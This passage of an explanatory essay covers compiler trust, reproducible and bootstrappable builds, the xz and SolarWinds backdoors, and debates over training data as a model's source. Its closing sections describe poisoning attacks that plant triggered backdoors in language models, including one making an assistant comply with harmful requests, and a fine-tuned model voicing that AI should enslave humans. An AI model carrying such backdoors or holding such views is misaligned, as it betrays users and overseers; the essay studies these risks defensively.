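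Wheeler converted the two compilers to a more common form of Lisp and used GNU Clisp as the trusted compiler. Stage2 was identical to the honest compiler and different from the malicious one. Printed as text, the honest compiler was about 60 lines long, and the malicious one had roughly 270 more. The extra lines included instructions for recognising the login program, which an honest compiler does not need.

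The final test was meant to show that DDC works on a large compiler. Wheeler and his colleague Aaron Hatcher first tried to check the copy of GCC that came with Fedora, a version of Linux. They gave up because Fedora hadn't recorded enough detail about how it built that copy, and even an engineer at Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, couldn't supply it. Wheeler instead built a new copy of GCC's C compiler, version 3.0.4, and checked it with Intel's compiler. He chose this old version partly because Intel's compiler couldn't easily compile the newer ones he tried.

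Again, the results did not match at first. According to GCC's instructions, the build process would rebuild the whole compiler at each stage, but it copied one library, libiberty, from the previous stage. The program that manages the build treated the compiled library as up to date because it was newer than its source, so the finished GCC contained code from two different compilers. Wheeler forced the build to recompile the library, and all seven files he compared then matched. The largest, the C compiler itself, was 6,247,750 bytes. Both builds also had to use a folder with the same name, because GCC writes the name into its own binary.

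Wheeler knows of at least one use of DDC outside his own work, on GNU Mes, a small C compiler used as a starting point for building a whole operating system from source. Developers compiled Mes on three versions of Linux with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got the same binary every time. Wheeler welcomes this but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because the systems had so much software in common.

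Only the malicious Lisp compiler in these tests had a backdoor, and Wheeler knew about it beforehand. Every mismatch in the tcc and GCC tests had an innocent cause. Someone who uses DDC on a large compiler will probably spend much more time on missing build details and minor bugs than on attacks. But two stray bytes are enough to fail the test, so an attacker would also find it very hard to hide a backdoor.

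### What a match can miss

A match shows only that the compiler's executable corresponds to its source, so a backdoor written openly in the source will pass the test. Wheeler gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio, which was found in 2016 to be quietly adding code to people's programs to report on how they ran. DDC wouldn't normally detect this, since the compiler may have been doing exactly what its source specified.

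As in Thompson's attack, the malicious source needs to exist in only one version of the compiler. Suppose version 1 is clean, version 2 has a self-copying backdoor in its source, and version 3 has clean source again but is compiled with version 2. Wheeler calls this a "pop-up" attack. Someone who reads only the source of versions 1 and 3 will miss it.

DDC can also miss the backdoor. If the checker treats version 2 as the parent of version 3, stage1 is compiled from malicious source and inserts the backdoor into stage2, which then matches the corrupted binary. The central proof is still correct, but its assumption that sP describes a compiler that translates sA correctly is false. The checker therefore has to review the parent's source as well as the source of the compiler under test. If version 3 is supposed to be its own parent, the check does not use version 2's source, and the backdoor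 will cause a mismatch. Wheeler advises repeating DDC for every release before anybody uses it as a compiler, or at least at unpredictable times.

Another objection is that separately written compilers may not be very independent. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had different programmers write programs to the same specification, and the programs tended to fail on the same inputs. If two compilers mistranslate the source in the same way, DDC won't detect it. Wheeler replies that Knight and Leveson were studying accidental errors over a million test inputs, whereas DDC has only one pair of inputs, sP and sA, and is meant to detect deliberate changes. Two teams might well misread the same difficult passage in a specification, but they are very unlikely to write the same self-copying backdoor by accident.

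Two compilers are unlikely to contain the same backdoor by accident, but an attacker could corrupt both on purpose. However, the defender can choose the trusted compiler after the attack has taken place, so the attacker would have to put backdoors with exactly the same effect into every compiler the defender might pick. The defender can make this harder by repeating the check with several compilers, or using a compiler and a computer that are older than the compiler under test. An old compiler is unlikely to contain a backdoor aimed at a program that didn't exist yet, as long as the defender can be sure that the old copy is genuine.

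### Almost identical results

Harmless differences, such as the padding in tcc, can spoil the comparison. Another common one is the time of compilation, which some file formats record. Wheeler accepts that ignoring such differences is sometimes legitimate, but he warns that it can be "extremely difficult" to show that a difference is harmless when an adversary may have put it there.

No general test can determine whether two programs behave alike. If one existed, an attacker could write two programs that run the test on themselves and then make its result wrong, by behaving differently if the result is "alike" and identically if it is "different".

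Timestamps are a simpler case. If the operating system stores the time separately from the file, a program has to look it up deliberately, and a reviewer can search the source for code that does so. Such code is harder to find if the time is stored inside the file, because programs read file contents for many reasons.

Wheeler prefers to avoid the problem. In the tcc test, he compared a library before another tool packed it into a format that records the time. Where this is impossible, the checker may be able to give both builds the same clock reading. Otherwise, Wheeler suggests matching the builds exactly at some earlier point and then showing that the later steps do not introduce an attack. The checker then has to analyze only a few known steps instead of comparing two arbitrary programs.

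### Which tools count as the compiler?

Malka and colleagues argue that DDC would miss their self-copying backdoor in the build tool `strip`. DDC uses a different compiler but the same `strip`, so the tampered tool "sits on both sides of the comparison and cancels out".

Wheeler had already considered attacks of this kind in his 2005 paper on the self-compiling case, where he called assemblers and loaders, two other tools that handle compiled code, excellent places for an attack. His dissertation addresses them by widening the meaning of "compiler". In the formula, cA can stand for every program that the checker wants to test, up to all the software on the machine, and sA for their source code. The proofs still apply because they don't depend on what cA contains.

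To cover strip in this way, the checker would need a copy of strip from an independent source as well as an independent compiler. The checker would use both to build a new compiler and a new strip, then use those to build a second pair. Neither build would use the tampered strip, so the final strip would be clean and would not match the tampered one.

Malka and colleagues are right about DDC as Wheeler demonstrated it. His GCC test left out the assembler, the linker (which joins pieces of compiled code into one program) and the standard C library, so the same copies of these could have affected both results. Wheeler is right that the method can include such tools, but each one adds work. The checker needs the tool's source code, an independent program that can do the same job, and a build that gives identical results. The checker also has to realise that the tool needs to be included, and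 strip is easy to overlook because it never handles source code. Including everything would solve this, but Wheeler never tried it, and his dissertation lists recompiling an entire operating system as future work.

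## Reproducible builds and small bootstrap seeds

Diverse double-compiling checks whether the result stays the same when the compiler changes. To test whether a build is reproducible, several people repeat it on their own machines with the same tools and compare the results bit for bit. This provides less evidence about the compiler, but it works for any program, and tens of thousands of software packages now pass the test.

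### The same source, the same bits

A build is reproducible if it gives bit-for-bit the same output whenever the source, environment and instructions are the same. For Lamb and Zacchiroli, the same environment means the same versions of every tool and library that the build needs. The rest of the machine, such as its clock or the name of its user, may vary, but the output must still be identical.

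Many builds fail this test at first, either because some detail of the machine gets into the output or because arbitrary choices in the build differ from run to run. Most of the causes below have a simple fix.

| What varies | How it changes the output | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A tool writes the date of the build into the file | Leave the date out, or use the date of the last change to the source |
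| Folder | The compiler records where the source files were | Record only their place within the project |
| File order | The operating system lists files in no fixed order, and the build joins them in that order | Sort the list |
| Archive details | An archive stores each file's owner and time of change | Use fixed values |
| Random choices | A program draws random numbers, or goes through a table with no fixed order | Fix the random seed, or sort the table |
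| Parallelism | Several tasks run at once and finish in an unpredictable order | Sort the results before writing them |
| Unused memory | Gaps between pieces of data hold whatever was there before | Fill the gaps with zeros |

Lamb and Zacchiroli call dates by far the biggest cause of differences between builds. Some file formats require a date, so the Reproducible Builds project proposed a standard setting, SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, that gives every build tool the same date to use instead of the current time. Sorting the results of parallel tasks removes the variation they cause, because the tasks give the same results in any order.

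Early projects ran the whole build inside a closed environment that looked the same on every machine. This makes builds slower, and most such environments can't remove arbitrary choices like the order in which tasks finish. Lamb and Zacchiroli prefer to fix the programs instead.

Debian, one of the largest versions of Linux, looks for the faults by building each package twice under conditions that differ as much as possible. There are more than 30 variations. For example, the second build's clock is 18 months ahead, and a file system called disorderfs reverses the order of the files. If the two results differ, a tool called diffoscope unpacks both and shows where, but a person still has to work out why.

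### Independent rebuilders

Someone who wants to repeat a build has to know which tools to install. Wheeler had to give up on Fedora's copy of GCC because nobody had recorded which tools built it. Debian now writes a .buildinfo text file whenever it builds a package. The file lists the version of the source, the exact version of every tool and library the build needed, and the hashes of the finished packages.

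An independent rebuilder repeats a published build and reports whether the result matches. The rebuilder installs the package versions listed in the .buildinfo file, runs the build and compares hashes. Much of this is automatic. A server program called rebuilderd watches a distribution's official packages and tries to reproduce them (Reproducible Builds, 2026).

Suppose several rebuilders all report the same hash as the distributor. If at least one of them is honest and has a clean machine and the right source, then the distributor's file is what the build tools produce from that source, because that rebuilder really did run the build and got the same hash. Users don't need to know which rebuilder was honest.

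Rebuilders won't always agree, so users need a rule for disagreements. Lamb and Zacchiroli suggest that users might trust the hash that more than half of the rebuilders report. This requires an honest majority, which is a much stronger assumption than one honest rebuilder. Suppose each of five rebuilders independently has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt. A user who insists on five matches will accept a bad file only if all five are corrupt, a 1 in 100,000 chance. A user who follows the majority will accept it if any three are corrupt, a chance of about 0.9 percent. But a single corrupt rebuilder can block a good file for the stricter user, and there is a 41 percent chance that at least one is corrupt.

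These figures depend on the rebuilders being independent. One intruder could compromise five rebuilders who all rent machines from the same company. The rebuilders also all install the same compiler, because they use the version listed in the .buildinfo file.

### From GNU tools to Debian's new rule

*Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2024) traces the practice to work by the company Cygnus on the free GNU programming tools in the early 1990s. It attracted little interest until the developers of Bitcoin adopted it in 2011, followed in 2013 by those of Tor Browser, a browser for using the web anonymously. Both groups had good reason to fear tampering with their builds. The Reproducible Builds project began in 2014 with the aim of making all of Debian reproducible.

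In May 2026, Debian's release team announced in *bits from the release team* that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now blocks new packages that can't be reproduced from entering "testing", the collection that becomes the next stable version. It also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Unreproducible packages that were already in testing can apparently stay.

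Debian could adopt the rule because few packages were failing. When the rule took effect, Debian's rebuilder site, reproduce.debian.net, showed that more than 98 percent of builds reproduced on every type of processor, according to Borisov's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*. A separate test service run by Reproducible Builds showed a lower rate for the same collection on ordinary PC processors, where 36,485 packages, or 95.4 percent, were reproducible and 3.3 percent built but came out different.

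The test service builds a package twice and compares the results to see whether the package can be reproduced. The rebuilder site recreates the recorded environment and compares its result with the package that Debian distributes. Only this second comparison could reveal tampering by an intruder on Debian's build machines. It is probably also the easier test to pass, because the rebuilder site tries to copy the original build conditions rather than vary them.

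Arch Linux has independent rebuilders too. Drexel and colleagues set one up and used it to find a security-relevant packaging fault in 16 packages related to Certbot, a program that obtains security certificates for websites. The fault was an honest mistake, like the mismatches in Wheeler's tests.

Some experts doubted that this could work for much larger collections. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) tested it on Nixpkgs, the package collection behind NixOS, in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* They ran 709,816 package builds from 17 snapshots dated 2017 to 2023 and compared the results with the binaries the project had distributed at the time. More than 99 percent of the builds compiled. Between 69 and 91 percent matched exactly, depending on the snapshot, and the share generally rose over the years. A later study of 1,321,000 builds found up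 to 93 percent matching in 2024, according to luj.fr's *Publications*.

In June 2020, an exception to the trend, only 6 percent of the Python packages matched, because an update to pip, the standard Python installer, had changed how it compiled files. By April 2023 the figure was 98 percent. A single tool can therefore make thousands of packages unreproducible at once, and one fix can restore them. The researchers examined 100 fixes and in 93 found no sign that the developer had been thinking about reproducibility.

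Dates accounted for only about 15 percent of the mismatches in Nixpkgs, perhaps because its standard build process already sets SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH. The researchers searched automatically for four common causes, including dates, which together explained about a fifth of the mismatches. The rest would need individual investigation.

### Where rebuilding still fails

Reproducibility is much lower on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers download packages. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) tried to rebuild 10,449 popular releases with two automatic tools, macaron and oss-rebuild. Macaron produced a package for 68 percent of the releases, but only 15.4 percent of those packages were identical to the published files. Oss-rebuild produced a package for 57 percent, of which only 19.1 percent were identical.

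Python can't be the main reason, since 98 percent of the Python packages in Nixpkgs matched. Nixpkgs has an exact recipe for each package, while a PyPI rebuilder often has to guess. Macaron failed most often, in 1,400 cases, because it couldn't find the project's source code. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, points out that PyPI packages don't record which source they came from. The format for finished packages has a place to list the build tools, but the format for source packages doesn't.

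Dietrich and White also wrote a program, daleq4py, that applies fixed rules to remove harmless differences before comparing two packages. It accepted 60.2 and 78.9 percent of the rebuilds that had used equivalent source. This is useful, but somebody now has to trust the rules, and Wheeler's warning about differences that only look harmless applies to them.

Much of the software used to train neural networks comes from PyPI. The study left out 1,731 releases with compiled parts, which neither tool can rebuild. This group includes packages that mix Python with C++ or CUDA, the language for programming Nvidia's chips, and training relies heavily on such packages.

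A build can also stop being reproducible over time. F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, checks whether an app is reproducible when it publishes it. Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had passed this check. Only 83.7 percent could still be built, mostly because something the build needed had disappeared. Of those, 94 percent still matched, Reproducible Builds (2026) notes. About a fifth of the versions that had passed could therefore no longer be reproduced. To keep builds reproducible, somebody has to preserve the tools as well as list them.

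Even where packages match, most users get little direct protection. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann say that users need signed results from several rebuilders and an installer that checks them before installing anything. Few systems offer this yet. Cannon suggests that PyPI could at least display the name of a trusted party that has reproduced a file. For now, a mismatch mostly alerts developers, who then have to investigate.

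### SolarWinds and xz

The maintainer of the Rust language in openSUSE, another version of Linux, wrote in 2024 that reproducible builds have "no impact on the security of a supply chain" and take a great deal of time, energy and resources. SolarWinds is a good counterexample to the first claim, at least in principle. The xz backdoor, which prompted the comment, is a harder case.

The SolarWinds malware changed Orion's source only on the company's build system. If SolarWinds had compiled Orion again on a separate, clean machine, the second binary would have lacked the backdoor and differed from the first. To hide the difference, the attackers would have had to infect the second machine as well. The attack became public more than six months after the last infected update, so a routine rebuild could have exposed it much sooner.

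However, Orion's build would have had to be reproducible beforehand. Otherwise the two binaries would have differed even without tampering, and a difference would not have revealed an attack. Outsiders also couldn't have done the check, because Orion's source code was not public. SolarWinds would have had to do it internally or give an auditor access. Dietrich and White mention an open project, ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package on PyPI. Attackers hijacked its automatic build process and added a cryptocurrency miner. Anyone could have rebuilt that package from the public source and seen a difference, provided the build was reproducible.

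Xz is a compression program that most versions of Linux use. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent about three years gaining its maintainer's trust, then added a backdoor without needing to break into a build machine. The backdoor interfered with ssh, the standard program for logging in to a computer remotely, to let its maker run commands on other people's computers, and it responded only to a particular key. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found it in March 2024 while investigating why ssh had become half a second slower.

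The backdoor's harmful machine code was in the public source, disguised as damaged or compressed files for testing xz. The altered build script that activated it was only in the release archive, the package of source files that Jia Tan prepared and signed for each new version. The script unpacked the hidden code and added it to liblzma, the library that other programs use to read xz files.

Most distributions built xz from the release archive, which contained the backdoor. An honest rebuilder who used the same archive and settings would have produced the same backdoored library and reported a match, because the binary corresponded to its stated source.

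Malka (2025) proposes a different comparison in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*. He would build xz once from the release archive and once from the copy of the public source that GitHub generates automatically, then compare the two libraries. If the maintainer made the archive honestly, the libraries should be identical.

Release archives often contain extra files for good reasons, such as manual pages and ready-made build scripts, so a difference between the two sets of source files is not very suspicious. Comparing the finished libraries ignores any extra file that doesn't affect the result.

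When Malka first tried this on the backdoored version, the libraries matched. The attackers had targeted Debian and Fedora, and their script checked for signs of these systems before doing anything. NixOS lacked one of the settings it looked for. After Malka added the setting by hand, the libraries differed. The one from the release archive was 258 kilobytes instead of 210, and contained a function, _get_cpuid, that the other lacked. He knew which setting to add because he already knew about the backdoor. Somebody running the check on NixOS in early 2024 would have seen a match, though the same check on Debian or Fedora should have failed.

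The comparison would also have missed the backdoor if Jia Tan had put the activating script in the public source, because both builds would then have included it. But reviewers could then have noticed the script, which is presumably why Jia Tan didn't put it there. Malka's method forces an attacker to put malicious code in the public source, where somebody still has to look for it.

Another weakness is that NixOS needs xz to unpack the source of other basic tools, so the suspect copy has already helped to build the system on which the second build runs. In theory, it could tamper with the second build and make the results match. Malka thought this would be extremely complex and that it was safe to assume it hadn't happened. The strip attack, which he and his colleagues carried out the following year, makes that assumption look a little less safe, although xz, unlike strip, does not normally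 modify finished programs.

Distributions have started to pay more attention to release archives. PostgreSQL, a database system, makes its archives reproducible, so anyone can confirm that they came from the public source. Reproducible Builds (2025) reported that Debian has a new service, orig-check, that tries to regenerate the archives it receives. Arch Linux has decided to use sources that are easier to inspect, as a contributor explained in the talk *transparent sources for arch linux packages*. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) suggests isolating build phases from one another, which would have kept the hidden code out of liblzma.

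### A shared bootstrap seed

Rebuilding can also fail when the source is clean and every rebuilder is honest. A reproducible build gives the same output to everyone who uses the same source and tools, so rebuilders who all use the same corrupted tool will still get matching outputs.

In the toy language from the previous section, the honest compiler is 12 and the corrupted one is 129. Suppose a distribution ships 129 and says that it compiled the source ab with 129. A hundred honest rebuilders download 129, use it to compile ab, get 129 and report a match. The careful record of the build environment even helps the attacker, because it ensures that every rebuilder uses the corrupted copy.

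Rebuilding the tools first does not help either if everyone starts from the same prebuilt bootstrap seed. A corrupted tool in the seed can pass its backdoor on to the tools that users install, as Malka and colleagues showed with `strip`, and every rebuilder will get the same result.

The researchers who reported the high figures for Nixpkgs downloaded each package's build tools ready-made from the project's own server and rebuilt only the package itself. This was sensible, since it let them test packages separately and in parallel. But a match shows that the package corresponds to its source only if the downloaded tools were sound.

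One solution is to test the compiler with diverse double-compiling, and the other is to make the bootstrap seed small enough for people to read.

### Starting from 357 bytes

A bootstrappable build starts from a very small binary seed and builds everything else from readable source. The NixOS seed includes a whole C compiler, so nobody can realistically check it by reading it. Guix, a related Linux distribution, has reduced its seed to a 357-byte program. Guix developers Janneke Nieuwenhuizen and Ludovic Courtès described the method in 2023.

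The 357-byte program, called hex0, does almost nothing. It reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a text file and writes the corresponding bytes, ignoring any comments. For example, the digits B8 01 00 00 00 are an instruction that puts the number 1 into one of the processor's registers, and the programmer can say so in a comment on the same line. So hex0 can turn an annotated list of machine instructions into a working program. The builders then go on in small steps:

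1. They use hex0 to make a slightly better version of itself, which also understands labels. Programmers no longer have to count the bytes between one instruction and another.
2. With this they make a simple assembler, a program that lets people write short names for instructions in place of digits.
3. They write a small C compiler in the assembler's language. It understands only part of C, but that is enough to compile a better compiler written in C.
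4. This leads to GNU Mes, which includes a more capable C compiler.
5. Mes compiles tcc, the small compiler from Wheeler's first demonstration.
6. Tcc compiles an old version of GCC, which compiles newer versions until the builders reach a modern one.

At each step, the source is text that a person can read, and the program that translates it came from the step before. No stage needs an older binary of the same compiler, so a backdoor like Thompson's could only come from the source or the 357-byte bootstrap seed. The seed is 714 hexadecimal digits, or about ten lines of text. Thompson's backdoor added 2,194 bytes to his compiler, about six times the size of the seed.

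The chain increases the need to review source code, because somebody has to read the source of every stage, including old versions of GCC that nobody would otherwise use. A malicious line in the source of any stage could corrupt everything that follows. But reviewers can find such a line by reading the source, which was impossible with the backdoor in Thompson's compiler.

A bootstrap can also start from a Unix shell, the program that runs typed commands. According to Reproducible Builds, Laurent Huberdeau's C compiler pnut can build itself and tcc from readable files with any standard Unix shell. A shell is much larger than a 357-byte seed, but there are many independently written ones, so someone could run pnut with several of them and compare the results, as in diverse double-compiling.

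Reproducible builds and bootstrappable builds depend on each other. If two people on different machines start from the same 357 bytes and get identical copies of GCC, neither has to trust the other's computer. Without reproducible builds, everyone would have to repeat the whole chain and rely on their own machine.

The 357 bytes still need an operating system to run, and Guix also uses a ready-made copy of Guile, the language its build instructions are written in, to start each step. Below these are the firmware and the processor. Any of these could change a file while the chain is running, or show a clean copy of the 357 bytes to anyone inspecting them, as Wheeler feared an infected system might do with a compiler. People can repeat the chain on different operating systems and on processors from different makers. A backdoor in only one of them should then cause a mismatch, but a backdoor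 shared by all the available processors would not.

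## What counts as the source of a trained model

All the defences so far compare a binary with its source. People rarely disagree about what counts as the source of ordinary software, but they do disagree about neural networks. Debian and Guix developers, who did much of the work on reproducible and bootstrappable builds, have argued about it since at least 2018. Linux distributions include programs that play backgammon or recognise printed text, and some of these need a file of weights. A distribution that promises its users source code has to decide what to publish alongside that file.

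### Debian's withdrawn proposal

Debian's official collection, "main", accepts only free software, which must come with source code. Many developers decide what counts as source by using a definition from the GPL, a widely used free-software licence, which says that source is the form people prefer to work on when they modify a program. Zacchiroli (2025) reminded them that Debian's own guidelines say only "source code", without this definition. Verhelst (2025) added that Debian already applies the term to drawings and office documents, so extending it to training data would not be strange.

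In April 2025 Mo Zhou, a Debian developer, proposed a vote on models that have a free licence but come without their training data or training program. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) would have kept such models out of main. It left open whether they could go into "non-free", a separate section for software that doesn't meet Debian's guidelines. Eight developers seconded the proposal. Ian Jackson (2025), who supported it, read it as requiring both the data and the training program to be in main.

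Debian published Zhou's reasoning with the proposal. Like Karpathy's, it starts by comparing training with compilation. Someone with only the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. But they can't do much to change its basic design or the way it splits text into pieces, and the splitting matters to anyone who wants to add a new language. Zhou thought that if Debian treated fine-tuning as the only kind of modification, it would exclude the people most able to improve a model.

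Zhou also gave a security argument. If a model has a fault, only its original developer can fix the cause. Everybody else receives a new file of numbers and can't tell what has changed.

Debian published Zhou's own estimate that the rule would keep almost every useful model out of main. One benefit would have been that the volunteers who host copies of Debian's archive wouldn't have to store models of 10 gigabytes or more.

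In *Counter-Proposal* (2025), Thorsten Glaser asked for a stricter rule, under which all the works used in training would have to be available, auditable and freely licensed. Debian would either train the model itself or make sure that somebody else could do so and get the same result. The two results could differ in their bits as long as experts found no functional difference. Glaser's example was a pair of processor instructions, 31 C0 and 33 C0, which both set the same register to zero. An expert can confirm this from the processor's manual, but there is no manual for weights. If two sets of weights differ slightly in a billion places, nobody can tell by looking whether the difference matters, so Wheeler's warning about differences that only seem harmless applies even more strongly.

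Zhou withdrew the proposal on 8 May 2025, 17 days after the discussion began. Zhou wrote in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) that the community was "underprepared" to vote, because people with other views had not had enough time to write their own proposals and nobody knew how many existing packages the rule would affect. Zhou wanted to scan the whole archive for files that might be models.

Zhou also planned a demonstration for people who regard weights as source. Zhou would use a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, to plant a backdoor in a toy network with only software and data already in main, and then ask these people to remove the backdoor by editing the weights.

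Debian hasn't settled the question since. Glaser resubmitted the counter-proposal in February 2026. In August the developers voted on whether contributors may use AI tools in their work, but Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) didn't define the source of a model.

### The case for weights

Sam Hartman made the main case against Zhou's proposal in *A Model Can Be a Preferred form of Modification* (2025). Training a large model costs so much that people who want to change one usually start from the weights, and Hartman doubted that they would start from the data even if they had it. Hartman compared this to the language Smalltalk, where programmers often change a running system and save a snapshot of it. Hartman's alternative would have let weights count as source in some cases, but not if the developers kept a better form for themselves.

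Russ Allbery (2025) was not convinced and compared fine-tuning to using a library. Most programmers use the standard C library without ever wanting to change it, but Debian wouldn't ship it without source, because someone occasionally does want to change it. Allbery also distrusted the argument because it was "appealingly convenient". Treating training data as source is very hard in practice, so people have a motive to find reasons why it isn't.

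Hartman's best example was the spam filter. A common type learns from thousands of real messages, both wanted and unwanted. The senders own the copyright, and spammers won't grant a free licence for messages used to block spam. Hartman complained that under Zhou's rule, no amount of goodwill could get a good spam filter into main. This is a strong objection to the proposal as a rule about freedom, but it doesn't affect whether users can verify the filter.

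The GPL's test can also be inconclusive. Vernon (2025) wondered what the backgammon program's developers would count as their preferred form if they threw away their training data and started again whenever they needed a new network.

Much of this dispute arises because people use "source" in two senses. People who want to modify a model may well prefer to work from the weights. People who want to know where the weights came from need something else to compare them with. If the weights are their own source, every model matches its source, including one with a backdoor, because any file is identical to itself. For provenance, then, the source has to include the data and the training program, whether or not Debian decides to call them source.

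### A description instead of the data

In a 2025 draft, Aigars Mahinovs proposed a compromise that treated "Training Data Information", a full account of what the data were and how the developers obtained them, as the real source. He classed the data themselves as an intermediate product of the build, like the files a compiler generates partway through building a program. Debian would not have to store or distribute the data.

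Mahinovs took the idea from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software. Its Open Source AI Definition requires developers to publish the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. Developers must list public data and say where to get them. They can withhold private data if they describe them fully.

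In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the organisation explains that it wanted open source AI to be possible in fields such as medicine, where developers can't legally share patients' records. It also denies that training data are source code. People write the Linux kernel and other people can read it, but a language model acquires its behaviour during training, often in unpredictable ways. Volunteers found that Meta's Llama 2 did not meet the definition but that a few models did, including Pythia and OLMo, which research groups released with their data.

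The definition is reasonable for people who want to build on a model, but it can't be used to check that a model matches its stated source when some of the training data are private. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its own records and describes them carefully. Another hospital follows the description with its own patients' records and gets a model that works about as well but has completely different weights. The weights would also differ if somebody had tampered with the original, so the second hospital can't tell from the mismatch whether anyone did.

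Public data are better, but only while they remain available. The Open Source Initiative acknowledges that links break and files disappear, which is also why many F-Droid apps can no longer be rebuilt. Mahinovs suggested that hashes could identify the exact version of the data, but a hash can only be used to verify a copy that somebody has kept.

### The argument among Guix developers

The Guix debate, two years before Debian's, was more directly about backdoors. In April 2023, on the project's mailing list, Nathan Dehnel objected to including models without their training data, because an attacker can hide a backdoor in the weights. Simon Tournier replied (2023) that retraining was the wrong remedy, because it takes a lot of expertise and, if the new model differed from the original, nobody could easily tell whether the original was biased or one side had made a mistake.

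Dehnel (2023) thought this was giving up too early. In the 1980s, somebody could have dismissed source code as a defence against backdoors because ordinary users found compiling hard and nobody could produce identical binaries. Identical binaries were possible even then, but difficult to produce, and for a long time some of the benefits of having the source were theoretical.

Debian's new rule on reproducible packages partly supports Dehnel's position. But Debian made its packages reproducible mostly through small repairs, after which rebuilding them takes little computation. Retraining a large model takes about as much computation as training it did. Mahinovs spoke of billions of dollars' worth of hardware and millions of dollars in electricity for each reproduction. There are also technical obstacles to getting exactly the same weights.

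Small models are much easier to retrain. Matthias Urlichs thought that Debian could retrain the backgammon and text-recognition networks fairly easily if copyright allowed it. Pappacoda (2025) likewise wrote in *why you cannot apt install an llm yet* that large language models are too big for Debian to retrain, but that many models are not large language models. Even a model that plays a game can require a lot of computation, though. According to Debian's description of the Go program Leela Zero, recomputing the weights of its predecessor AlphaGo Zero would take an estimated 1,700 years on ordinary hardware.

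Tournier accepted that identical rebuilds are worth having and that they protect against the trusting-trust attack. But he also made an argument that doesn't depend on cost, which is that identical rebuilds reproduce flaws. His example was Pillow, a Python package for handling images. Guix could build it identically every time, and every copy had the same security hole until somebody who understood the code wrote a fix. In the same way, exact retraining on bad data would produce the same bad model. Tournier wrote that only human expertise protects against such flaws.

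Dehnel agreed that exact retraining would not be enough, and replied that if the developers publish everything they used, there are two possible outcomes. Retraining may give a model without the backdoor, which people can then use. Otherwise, the cause of the backdoor is in the published material, where an expert can notice it and warn others.

The first half of this is sound, but the second half relies on an expert finding the cause, which is much less certain with training data than with source code.

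Guix didn't reach a general rule. Courtès, who helped describe its 357-byte bootstrap, joined the discussion in May. He called neural networks "a threat to user autonomy", in a passage that zamfofex (2023) quoted, but was unsure whether the project could come up with general guidelines. In July, Tournier argued that weights are no different from icons, sounds or reference genomes, and that Guix should check their licence but only recommend that they can be recomputed. Somebody in Fedora's *Packaging Weights/Pre-trained models for PyTorch* similarly said that weights are ordinary content.

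### Can anyone review the data?

Tournier's objection can be turned into a short argument about the value of correspondence:

1. Correspondence makes software safer because people can review the source. Once they know that the binary matches it, what they learn from the source also applies to the binary.
2. People can't review the training data of a large model, because there are too many of them.
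3. Even if people could read all the data, they couldn't work out from them how the model would behave.
4. So proof that a model corresponds to its data gives less assurance than the same proof for a program.

The first premise is true. Reviewers miss things, as they did with the disguised test files in xz, but a programmer who suspects a particular line can usually find out what it does.

A model with 13 billion weights is small by current standards. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per weight, where a token is a word or part of a word. For this model, that gives 260 billion tokens, or very roughly 200 billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 6,000 years to read them all, and a thousand people would need six or seven years.

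This would matter less if an attacker had to corrupt a large share of the data, since a modest sample would reveal the problem. Earlier research on poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data) assumed that attackers controlled a fixed percentage of the data. At 0.1 percent, an attacker would need 260 million of the 260 billion tokens.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that far fewer poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the clean text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce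 gibberish.

The researchers measured this by perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model seems to be choosing among at each step, and counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, although the largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the training data.

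Random sampling is very unlikely to catch poisoning at this level. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest data set has 260 million documents, and about one in a million is poisoned. A reviewer who reads 10,000 of them at random has about a 1 percent chance of seeing a poisoned document.

An attacker could plausibly get 250 documents into a training set. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27 percent of a typical public training set. That is well over a thousand times the share their attack needed.

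The experiment taught models a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and more complicated behaviour might take more poisoned examples. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate test, they planted a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. They also poisoned the fine-tuning of a finished assistant so that it would comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

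Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents would also have been easy for a computer to find. Several hundred random tokens in a row look nothing like normal writing, and a simple filter would probably remove them. Other attacks leave less to find. Souly and colleagues mention work by Bouaziz and others, who got a model to learn a secret response that never appeared in its training data, so searching the data for that response would find nothing.

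### Behaviour that nobody planted

The third premise matters even when a data set is small enough to read. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. The fine-tuned model expressed harmful views, such as that AI should enslave humans, in about 20 percent of its answers to a selected set of questions. The original model never did so on the same questions.

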